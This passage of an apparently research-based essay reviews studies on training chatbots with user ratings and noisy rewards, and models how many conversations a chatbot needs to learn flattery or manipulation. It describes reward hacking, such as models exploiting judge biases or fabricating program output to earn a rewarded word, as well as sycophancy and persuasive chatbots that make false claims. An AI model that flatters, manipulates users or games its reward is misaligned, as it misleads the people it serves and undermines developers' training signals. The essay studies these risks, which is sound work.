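Praise also did not always mean that the answer was good. Liu and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 user messages that had led to praise, to criticism, or to neither in particular, and scored them with a tool that detects toxic language. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read them and found that users tended to praise the model when it did not refuse an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model past its safety training and used praise to encourage it. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were on average the best written, and the researchers suggest that these users were pleased with good answers to demanding questions. The samples relied on GPT-4o-mini's labels, so many of the "praise" messages were probably mislabeled, which would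 make any differences harder to detect. Still, the contrast between LMSYS and WildChat shows that the meaning of praise depends on who uses the product.

The researchers then trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, on this feedback. The method closest to training on ratings was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Williams and colleagues also used. In this study, praised replies served as good examples and criticised replies as bad ones. On MT-Bench, 80 short questions graded by a stronger model, Vicuna stayed at about 6.1 points, while Mistral rose from 3.1 to 3.9 with LMSYS data and to 5.1 with WildChat data. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, Vicuna got worse, and Mistral improved only with WildChat data. Learning from approval alone therefore helped in some cases and did harm in others, though errors in the automatic labels may explain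 part of the harm.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each criticised reply to address the user's complaint, and the small models trained on the rewritten replies. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered a random selection of requests without seeing any feedback. The table gives the resulting scores, where higher is better.

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, fresh answers | MT-Bench, rewritten to meet complaints | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, rewritten to meet complaints |
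| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on the short questions and hurt in all four on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that user feedback is a noisy learning signal.

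Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, instead attribute the problem to how answers are marked. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a language model plant an error in each in four different ways, producing 2,000 answers with known faults. In one, an instruction to delete inactive accounts became an instruction to delete all accounts. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with and without a simulated user's correction. The correction raised the share of faults fixed from 86 to 96 per cent for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 43 to 78 per cent for the smaller, Qwen3-8B. On 1,000 real complaints from public chats, the rates rose from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen.

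The researchers then used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which of the two improved versions was better. For the larger model's answers to the planted errors, it chose the version written without feedback 38 per cent of the time and the version written with feedback 27 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge chose it 55 per cent of the time on planted errors and 34 per cent on real complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback more often changed the style, and they think the judge favours such changes. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to mark their models, so the same bias could have hidden real gains.

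The two studies disagree about why feedback seemed not to help, but their measurements are compatible. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that a fairer judge would reverse the WildBench results. Their measure of success also favours feedback on real complaints, because it checks whether the new answer addressed the complaint, and only one of the two versions was written to do that. On real complaints, this automatic check agreed poorly with human annotators (kappa 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). The evidence from planted errors is much firmer, and it shows that a user's correction can contain information the model lacks.

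A star rating keeps little of that information. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues told the models only that something was wrong, which is about what a thumbs down conveys, the larger model's success rate rose by 3 points and the smaller one's by 10. A full correction raised the two rates by 9 and 32 points. A language model also judged that only 48 per cent of the real complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of these verdicts. A user who complains that a pasta recipe isn't vegan, for example, is describing a preference that the next user may not share.

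Both studies left out praise when they used the content of feedback to improve answers. A chatbot would learn to flatter from praise and high ratings, so the results are better evidence of how well feedback can correct mistakes than of how well it can teach influence.

### Training on rewards that are deliberately wrong

Researchers have studied the effect of noise on training more directly by corrupting rewards on purpose. They use tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program called a *verifier* can check each answer, so they know the true reward and can measure how much the corruption impairs learning.

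Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when a verifier makes random mistakes. Suppose it rejects a fraction FN of correct answers (false negatives) and accepts a fraction FP of wrong ones (false positives). A correct answer then earns on average 1 − FN and a wrong one earns FP, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − FN − FP

When the rewards contain no mistakes, the gap J is 1. When J is between 0 and 1, training still moves towards correct answers, but more slowly. At 0 it moves towards neither correct nor wrong answers, and below 0 it moves towards wrong ones. When the researchers used corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python programs, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

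Training can tolerate a lot of random error. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the rewards for some of the training questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that a model trained with rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions, where J is only 0.2, still improved from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent with clean rewards. At 50 per cent, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at 30 per cent, so the amount of error training can tolerate depends on the model as well as on J.

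The arrangement of the errors also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on programming problems with GRPO. When they reversed the scores of whole groups of attempts at random, performance stayed within one percentage point of training with correct scores up to a 20 per cent error rate, and within about two points at 30 per cent. It fell sharply at 40 per cent. The measurements were imprecise enough that a loss of nearly three points at 20 per cent was still plausible. Reversing a whole group's scores reverses its update. At a 20 per cent error rate, four groups in five push the model the right way and one pushes it the wrong way, so on average 60 per cent of the push remains.

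Reversing single attempts at random did more harm than reversing whole groups. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were reversed, though the 0.864 figure comes from only two training runs. Chat ratings are closer to the single-attempt case, because a customer's bad mood affects only that customer's rating.

Real mistakes are rarely random. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that some earlier results looked good because many of the supposedly wrong training answers were correct. Once these were removed, models trained on wrong answers did 8 to 10 per cent worse in mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Human annotators' errors in a task of turning questions into database queries lowered performance by 5 to 12 per cent. Gupta and Joshi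 reconcile this with the studies above by pointing out that Zhu and Kang used wrong answers produced by a model, not random reversals. Such errors push training consistently towards particular mistakes.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic verifier errors in models learning to add and subtract decimals. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it depends on something else about the question or answer, such as a particular word. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final score. To produce systematic errors, the researchers made the verifier accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly went on reasoning correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached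 without verifier errors. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", against 86 per cent without verifier errors.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it and its *conditional advantage*, which is how much better than average the answers containing it scored on the true reward. Common phrases led to a plateau if they went with good answers and to collapse if they went with bad ones. Rare phrases spread during training if they went with good answers and died out if they went with bad ones.

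Flattery resembles "Certainly" because language models already produce it often and a compliment can open a good answer. Telling the baker nothing about his rent is more like the phrases that went with bad answers. If the untrained chatbot seldom does this, these results suggest that training on ratings might remove the habit. The results support the sceptic on rare manipulation that makes answers worse, but not on flattery.

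Chatbots do not always learn to exploit systematic errors in their ratings. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who gave the language model that scored the answers eight biases. The chatbot learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. In another experiment, by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten training runs with the same faulty judge collapsed. The same shared bias can therefore affect one chatbot and not another, at least for a given length of training.

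Using the true reward some of the time can improve accuracy without removing other behavior that the noisy reward taught. Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect verifier at every tenth training step. In the plateau cases, accuracy climbed almost to the clean level, but in most runs the model kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct answers. A developer who mixed careful expert ratings into ordinary user ratings might get a similar result, with better answers that still open with a compliment. To remove the compliment, the experts would have to rate answers lower for including it.

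A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes two ways to adjust the training update so that on average it matches the update from clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that such corrections assume errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, and that nobody has tested them on errors a model can learn to trigger. To correct chat ratings, the developer would first have to know how much of each rating was due to flattery, which the rating doesn't show.

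These experiments differ from chat in two ways that matter for the sceptic. First, in most of them a correct answer earns the full reward and a wrong one earns nothing, so the signal is strong before any errors are added. A model that can learn from such a signal with 40 per cent random error might still miss a lift of 0.1 stars. Second, in the word experiments, the chosen word earned the full reward by itself, so the model had little reason to get the sums right. If a compliment adds only a tenth of a star, a chatbot trained on ratings still has almost as much to gain from good answers. It would therefore be more likely to keep improving while becoming more flattering than to stop improving, as the arithmetic models did.

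## How much a model shifts its users, compared with how much answers vary in quality

Premise 3 is that the model's effect on users' state is small compared with the differences in quality between its answers. We can compare a change in a person with a difference between texts by how much each changes the rating, because training responds to either only to that extent.

### The lift as a product

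When a behaviour works through user state, its rating lift is

δ = (shift in user state) × (change in rating per unit of shift)

The second factor is the *slope*. We measure the shift in standard deviations of the user state, and the slope in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of user state. Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot's remark in turn 2 about advisers who won't understand the baker's vision raises his trust by 0.1 standard deviations, and that a full standard deviation of extra trust raises the rating by 0.2 standard deviations. The lift is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 standard deviations of the rating, and with σ = 0.4, δ is 0.008.

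If a developer scores a thumbs up as 1 and a thumbs down as 0, and 80 per cent of the ratings are positive, σ is 0.4. The remark would raise the share of positive ratings from 80 to 80.8 per cent. This increase is small because it is the product of a small shift and a small slope, which supports premise 3.

The slope has to be causal. If users who trust a chatbot rate it highly, its good earlier answers may explain both the trust and the ratings. The shift also has to begin in the conversation that the user rates. If a month of chats slowly makes a user more attached to the chatbot and this raises his ratings, the higher ratings reward the later conversations rather than the earlier replies that changed him. Conversation-level rewards therefore mainly teach a chatbot to make changes that happen within minutes, such as a better mood, more trust or a new opinion.

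Flattery raises the rating directly by appealing to the user, so its total lift is that immediate gain plus any effect from changing the user's state.

### How far one conversation moves an opinion

Opinions are the most measured part of user state. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, in which 19 language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on their issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between people who had the conversation and a control group who did not. Participants had to complete two exchanges and could continue to ten. On average they completed seven, which took about nine minutes.

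The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points overall and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Users usually rate a conversation minutes after it ends, so fading is unlikely to protect them from this kind of influence.

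Assuming that opinions on an issue have a standard deviation of about 30 points, a change of 9.4 points is about 0.3 standard deviations. That is three times the shift in the illustration above, so the first factor in the product need not be tiny. But the researchers had instructed these models to persuade, so the figure is closer to the effect of deliberate persuasion than to the unintended effect of ordinary replies, such as help with a supplier list.

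The models persuaded mostly by supplying claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own views first, did worse than the plain instruction. Many of the claims were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Users who rate such a conversation may take the many claims as a sign of a thorough answer, so influence and apparent quality can rise together.

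Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points to persuasion on average, and never more than 1 point. They tried giving the model a participant's starting opinion and reasons, training it on data that included age, education and party, and letting a reward model use the same details. The small gains are evidence against the idea that a chatbot gains most by finding each person's particular weakness. They do little to show that noisy ratings can't teach a chatbot to influence its users, because a tactic that works on nearly everyone is easier to learn from noisy feedback than one that the model must match to each user.

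### What training on opinion change achieved

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, in two ways. First, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment. Second, they used GPT-4o and 56,283 conversations to build a *reward model*, which predicts a score for any new reply. Here the score was how much the participant's opinion would change, given the dialogue so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies (20 in the last experiment) and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

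Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the leading companies' own models, the method made almost no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, or about 0.6 overall. Imitating the most persuasive dialogues added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

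These results come from a much cleaner signal than a satisfaction rating. Participants gave their opinions both before and after the conversation, so the researchers could subtract the differences that existed at the start, whereas a user who leaves four stars has given no earlier score to compare. The researchers also directly measured what they wanted to change. A satisfaction rating would reflect a change of opinion only through the slope. At a slope of 0.2, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in opinion would change the rating by 0.06 standard deviations. Even with the cleaner signal, more than 56,000 conversations yielded between 0.6 and 2.3 points.

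That is limited evidence for the sceptic. The models already had instructions to persuade, so the reward model could only add to the effect of those instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues think the gain is probably a lower bound, because the reward model chose among replies written under a single instruction, not between different strategies. Picking the best of 12 drafts is also only one round of selection, while reinforcement learning goes through many.

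Credit assignment may explain why imitation failed. Many of the dialogues with the largest changes of opinion involved participants who were easy to persuade, and copying the model's replies in those dialogues teaches little. The reward model avoided part of this problem by comparing possible replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

### Mood, loneliness and trust

Trials of ordinary chatbot use have found smaller changes than the persuasion experiments. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open topics. After allowing for time spent, people who used either voice ended 0.03 to 0.04 points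 less lonely than people who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4. That is about 0.05 standard deviations, based on a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start. The largest difference between modes was in emotional dependence on the chatbot, which was 0.11 points lower with the expressive voice, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can compare versions but can't measure the effect of using one at all.

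*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a group who played word games every day instead of using a chatbot. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with other people after one week and after two, but not at the end.

Other trials changed how the chatbot behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of a Llama model by adding a fixed quantity to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The versions ranged in warmth from cold and formal to one that claimed to have feelings and sought friendship. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version each weekday. After a conversation, people's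 mood was 2.5 percentage points higher on the mood scale with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Over the month, the warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04).

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Some participants discussed personal problems with a *sycophantic* chatbot, which affirmed their views, and others with a neutral or challenging one. People felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, but the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. The chatbots kept no memory between sessions, so the increase reflects a change in the participants and not the chatbot getting to know them. Mood after a session and certainty about one's own view stayed flat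 or fell slightly. At the end, the sycophantic group's preference for asking friends and family over the chatbot was 0.19 standard deviations weaker than the neutral group's.

The illustration's shift of 0.1 standard deviations is therefore within the range these trials measured. But most of the trials recorded effects over weeks, and a reward for a single conversation would not credit those effects to the replies that began them.

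### Whether a changed user gives a higher rating

There is much less evidence on the slope. A direct test would improve some users' mood by means unrelated to the chatbot, give everyone the same answers, and compare the ratings. None of these trials did that, but some recorded both a change in users and a rating, and those results limit what the slope could be.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat, with either a model that endorsed their actions or one that did not. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The model had either no special instruction, an instruction to put accuracy before agreement, or one of two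 instructions to be sycophantic. The table compares some results of these two studies with those of Kirk and colleagues.

| Comparison | Difference in the user | Difference in the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsing against non-endorsing chatbot, one chat about a conflict | Belief in having been right: +1.03 on a 7-point scale | Answer quality: +0.46 on a 7-point scale |
| Warm against cold chatbot, four weeks | Mood after a chat: +2.5 percentage points | Engaging +7.4, likeable +5.4, helpful +0.2, on 100-point scales |
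| Uninstructed chatbot against one told to put accuracy first, three discussions | Opinion changed in 37.7 against 36.1 per cent of discussions | Satisfaction: +0.64 on a 5-point scale |

In the conflict study, endorsement made people surer they had been right and made them rate the answers higher. If the added conviction caused the whole rise in ratings, each point of conviction would add about 0.45 rating points. The true effect is probably smaller, because people also enjoy being told they were right, whether or not it makes them surer.

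Mood can't explain most of the warm chatbot's advantage either. Mood rose by 2.5 points and ratings of how engaging the chatbot was rose by 7.4, so each point of mood would have to add about three points to the rating to account for the gain. Helpfulness ratings hardly changed, so a developer would have rewarded the model's warmth by asking users whether they liked the chat, but would have given it almost no reward by asking whether the answer helped. The helpfulness estimate is imprecise, though, with a confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.3 points, so mood could still have a modest effect on that rating.

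The changes over the month are further evidence against a strong link between attachment and ratings. Each week, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. But the warm versions' advantage in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. If attachment strongly raised ratings, that advantage should have shrunk less, though boredom may have hidden some of attachment's effect.

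Naveed and Fain's participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version of the chatbot, but they rated the accuracy-first version lower. They lost confidence in their view in 13.9 per cent of discussions with that version, against 3.6 per cent with the uninstructed model. This loss of confidence is a change in user state and may have lowered their satisfaction, but the study cannot separate its effect from the effects of tone or dislike of disagreement.

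Evidence from real feedback is more mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Language models labelled the conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a theory about persecution. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users appeared to have acted or made a value judgment against their own values, and the researchers note that signs of this often included regret.

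A harmful change in the user can therefore go with higher or lower ratings, depending partly on whether the user notices it before rating the conversation. But the data compare different people. Someone who wants a theory confirmed may both adopt the chatbot's version of it and enjoy the conversation, so the data can't show that the new belief raised the rating.

### Appeals that work at once

A direct appeal to users can raise ratings without a slope, and its measured lifts are much larger than the illustration's 0.02 standard deviations. In the conflict study by Cheng and colleagues, rated quality rose by 0.46 points (confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). With about 400 people in each group, the standard-error formula σ × √(2/n) implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points, so the lift is about a third of a standard deviation, some 16 times the illustrative one.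 Ibrahim and colleagues found larger differences on two narrower questions. After one conversation, people rated a sycophantic chatbot 0.54 standard deviations higher than a neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 higher on validation, but practically the same on information. In a separate study, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

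Some of each lift in ratings may come from a change in the user during the conversation, such as becoming convinced that they are right. But a rating given at the end rewards the model for the whole lift, whatever its source, so most of the incentive to flatter would remain even if the effects on the user's state were weak.

These experiments compare chatbots that behaved one way throughout a conversation, but the policy gradient has to distinguish between single replies. A compliment in one reply would have a smaller effect. If it had a tenth of the conversation-long effect, its lift would be about 0.03 standard deviations, which is still larger than the lift from the illustrative remark that works through trust.

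Ratings rise with flattery only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Participants' judgments improved from critical to neutral or affirming replies, then fell for the two most flattering levels. Participants also did not find the most flattering replies warmer. The decline seemed smaller in some conversations about relationships. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which a moderate level of warmth appealed most and the warmest version was penalized.

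Current chatbots may already be near that peak. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in satisfaction between the uninstructed model and the two sycophantic versions, and the uninstructed model already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time on standard tests. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28 on their warmth scale, where the peak was around 0.5. So training on ratings might add only a little more flattery. The same ratings would also make flattery hard to remove, because the accuracy-first version scored about half a point lower than either sycophantic version.

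### Differences between answers to the same message

Premise 3 depends on how much answers vary in quality. When the baker asks about his plan, the model could give many replies, and training strengthens the ones that tend to score better. Differences in quality among these replies are what compete with influence. Ratings also differ widely from one user or question to another, but that variation doesn't compete with influence. Let q be the standard deviation of the rating that comes from differences in quality among the possible replies. It is one part of σ.

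None of these trials was designed to measure q. If we assume that σ is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and that q is 0.2, quality differences between replies account for a quarter of the variance. On these assumptions, premise 3 easily holds for the remark that works through trust, because its lift of 0.008 is 25 times smaller than q. The premise is false for sustained flattery, because a chatbot that endorses the user throughout has a lift of a third of a standard deviation, or about 0.13, which is of the same order as q.

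Premise 3 will weaken if chatbots improve until nearly every reply is accurate and well written. Replies to the same message will then differ less in quality, and influence will make up a larger share of the differences that ratings can reward. If q falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rest of the noise stays the same, the lift of the trust-building remark rises from 4 to 8 per cent of q. But σ falls only from 0.4 to 0.36, because most of the noise never came from the quality of the reply, so learning the remark would take only about a fifth fewer conversations. A developer who had far too little data before would still have too little if only the answers improved.

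The objection also assumes that replies keep differing in how much they influence the user while they become more alike in quality. The reward-model results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest otherwise. Selecting among drafts can increase persuasiveness only to the extent that the drafts differ in it, and the gain was about a quarter as large on the leading companies' models as on the open ones. The researchers suggest that heavily trained models may give more consistent replies, leaving less to choose from. If so, continued training also shrinks the variation in persuasiveness, and the policy gradient has fewer influential replies to strengthen. The evidence is indirect, since the reward model may also have been less accurate on those models.

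Data from deployed systems can't yet settle this question. In the feedback studied in *Who's in Charge?*, the proportion of conversations with potential to distort beliefs, judgments or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. The researchers suggest that users may have had fewer basic failures to complain about, which left these conversations as a larger share of the feedback, or that users may have become more willing to reveal their vulnerability. They could not tell which explanation was right. Better models also attract harder requests, on which answers may differ in quality as much as they did before.

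## How many conversations learning would take

Premise 4 is that learning to influence users takes more conversations than training uses. To test it, we can use a very simple model of the policy gradient to estimate how many conversations learning would take.

### One habit, one parameter

Suppose that in each conversation the chatbot either praises the user or doesn't, and that a single adjustable number θ sets how often it does. This number is a *logit*, which means that the probability of praise is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a logit of −2.9 gives about 5 per cent. The value of p before training on ratings is the *starting frequency*. Let B be 1 if the chatbot praised the user and 0 if it did not. The rating is then

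R = m + δB + σε

where m is the average rating without praise, δ is the rating lift, σ is the rating noise, and ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

For a logit, the term ∇ log π works out as B − p. It equals 1 − p when the chatbot praised the user and −p when it did not. If the baseline b is the average rating, m + δp, the update from one conversation is

ĝ = (R − b)(B − p) = δ(B − p)² + σε(B − p)

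The average of (B − p)² is p(1 − p), so the first term averages δp(1 − p). The second term averages zero, because the other causes of the rating are unrelated to whether the chatbot happened to praise this user. The average update is therefore δp(1 − p). The second term contributes σ²p(1 − p) to the variance, and the first adds less than δ²p(1 − p), which is negligible when the lift is much smaller than the noise.

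Over N conversations the updates add up to Nδp(1 − p) on average, with a standard deviation of σ√(Np(1 − p)). Let z be the first of these divided by the second, so that it counts how many standard errors the signal amounts to. Solving for N gives

N = z²σ² / (δ²p(1 − p))

Halving the lift quadruples the number of conversations needed. Comparing the average ratings of conversations with and without praise would require the same N, so in this simple case the policy gradient uses the data as efficiently as a direct comparison.

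The table uses z = 2, which means the sum of the updates points the right way about 98 per cent of the time. It uses σ = 0.4, the standard deviation of thumbs-up ratings when 80 per cent are positive. Three of the lifts come from the estimates in the previous section.

| Rating lift δ | N if p = 0.5 | N if p = 0.05 | N if p = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 (flattery throughout a conversation) | 150 | 800 | 38,000 |
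| 0.05 | 1,000 | 5,400 | 256,000 |
| 0.012 (one compliment) | 18,000 | 94,000 | 4.4 million |
| 0.01 | 26,000 | 135,000 | 6.4 million |
| 0.008 (a remark that builds trust) | 40,000 | 210,000 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 2.6 million | 13.5 million | 640 million |

The number of conversations needed ranges from a few hundred to hundreds of millions, so whether premise 4 is true depends on the kind of influence. It is false for a chatbot that already flatters some users throughout a conversation, because a few hundred ratings would reinforce the flattery. It is much more plausible for a rare remark that influences users through trust.

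The estimate of N assumes a baseline, which any reasonable developer would use. Without one, each update would have a variance of about 0.8 × p(1 − p) instead of 0.16 × p(1 − p), and N would be five times larger. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio because it scales the signal and the noise together, according to *SocialRL* (2026), an analysis of training on multi-turn dialogues.

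### Many turns, few raters and a receptive minority

The simple model has one decision per conversation. Suppose instead that the chatbot decides separately in each of T turns whether to make a certain remark, that the same logit sets the probability every time, and that the remark raises the rating only in one particular turn. The average update is still δp(1 − p), but the dilution that Pernot and Retault describe makes its variance T times larger, so N grows by a factor of T. With 12 turns, a lift of 0.01 and a starting frequency of 5 per cent, N rises from 135,000 to about 1.6 million.

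If the remark adds the same lift in every turn, the average update is T times larger and the variance is again T times larger, so N shrinks by a factor of T, to about 11,000. If the remark works in only k of the T turns, N changes by a factor of T/k². In a 12-turn chat, the larger average update offsets the larger variance when the remark works in three or four turns. A habit that works in more turns than that is easier to learn from a long chat than from a single exchange, even though the user gives only one rating.

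The factor of T also depends on whether the model treats all turns alike. If it has learned to make the remark only at the start of a chat, it has, in effect, a separate logit for early turns, and later turns no longer add noise to that logit.

Suppose a chatbot decides separately in each turn whether to pay a compliment, and starts by doing so 5 per cent of the time. If each compliment raises the rating by 0.012, learning to pay one in every turn would take about 7,800 conversations. The table gives only 800 for flattery that runs through a whole conversation, although the total lift is about the same. The first number is higher because separate decisions leave most conversations with one compliment or none, whereas an all-or-nothing tone makes flattering conversations clearly different from plain ones. Language models continue in the style of the text so far, so a chatbot that flatters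 in turn 1 is more likely to flatter again in turn 2. The true number therefore probably lies between the two.

If users rate only a fraction r of conversations, the developer needs N/r conversations to get N ratings. At one rating per 50 conversations, 135,000 ratings take 6.7 million conversations. The relevant δ is then the lift among the people who rate.

These factors multiply. If the trust-building remark, with its lift of 0.008, works in only one turn of 12 and one conversation in 50 gets a rating, learning it would take about 126 million conversations. That is more than 300 times the roughly 390,000 needed to learn compliments that work in every turn, at the same rating rate. Both figures assume a starting frequency of 5 per cent and the same raters.

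Averages over all users can hide a group that responds strongly. Suppose that 2 per cent of users rate a conversation 0.15 higher when the chatbot encourages a grand plan, and that the others don't react. The average lift is 0.003. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it needs about 1.5 million conversations to learn to encourage grand plans, and it then does so with everybody. If it can recognise the receptive users from what they write, it needs only about 600 conversations with them, which occur among 30,000 conversations overall. In general, when a fraction f of users respond, the number of conversations needed, N, is multiplied by 1/f² without recognition and by 1/f with it.

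The model doesn't have to recognise receptive users accurately to learn faster. Suppose it picks out a group that includes every receptive user, but in which only one person in ten is receptive. The average lift within the group is then 0.015, and the model needs about 300,000 conversations, ten times as many as with perfect recognition and a fifth as many as with none. The small average effects in the previous section therefore don't rule out fast learning about a minority. But the receptive users have to be recognisable from their messages, and the model has to behave in the relevant way towards them often enough to get ratings for it.

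### Drift against a random walk

A policy-gradient step changes the logit after every batch, however weak the evidence, so N is not like the sample size of a study, which must be large enough to give a significant result. With a lift of 0.01, a starting frequency of 5 per cent and batches of 1,000 conversations, a single step moves the logit in the right direction only about 57 per cent of the time. But the steps add up in the weights, so no single batch has to provide clear evidence that praise works. After 135 batches, the sum of the steps is in the right direction about 98 per cent of the time.

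The logit follows a random walk with a drift. The random part grows with the square root of the number of conversations, while the drift grows in proportion to the number itself. Early on, whether the habit becomes more or less common depends mostly on chance. After about N conversations, with z at 2, the drift is twice the typical size of the random part, and the ratio keeps growing after that.

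Training can therefore shift a chatbot towards influence with fewer than N conversations. Suppose a chatbot has 100 unrelated habits, each with a lift of 0.01 and a starting frequency of 5 per cent, and is trained on 8,400 conversations, at which z is 0.5. On average, 69 of the habits would become more common and 31 less common. A researcher would struggle to show that training had strengthened any particular habit, yet the chatbot as a whole would have become more influential. The shift would be small, since at the cautious learning rate worked out below, the average habit would rise from 5 per cent to about 5.4 per cent. But the concern doesn't depend on whether training could teach the chatbot one specific manipulation.

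The program multiplies ĝ by the *learning rate* η before adding it to the weights, so a larger η moves the logit further at each step. Changing η scales drift and noise equally at first, so η doesn't appear in the formula for N. It matters once p starts to move, because at a high rate a few lucky or unlucky ratings can change p a lot. If bad luck makes the habit rare, the chatbot produces few new examples from which training could make it common again.

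Mathematicians study this in *multi-armed bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with noisy payoffs. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, models the updates as a continuous process with drift and random motion. With two options and noise of one unit, he shows that the policy gradient learns efficiently if the learning rate is smaller than the gap between the two average payoffs. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, study the same process, which they call the hardest situation for learning because at each instant the noise is much larger than the signal. They prove that the policy settles on the best option at any constant learning rate if training continues forever. Their bound on the losses along the way also requires the rate to stay below 2Δ/(dσ²),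 where d is the number of options, Δ is the gap and σ is the noise on every option.

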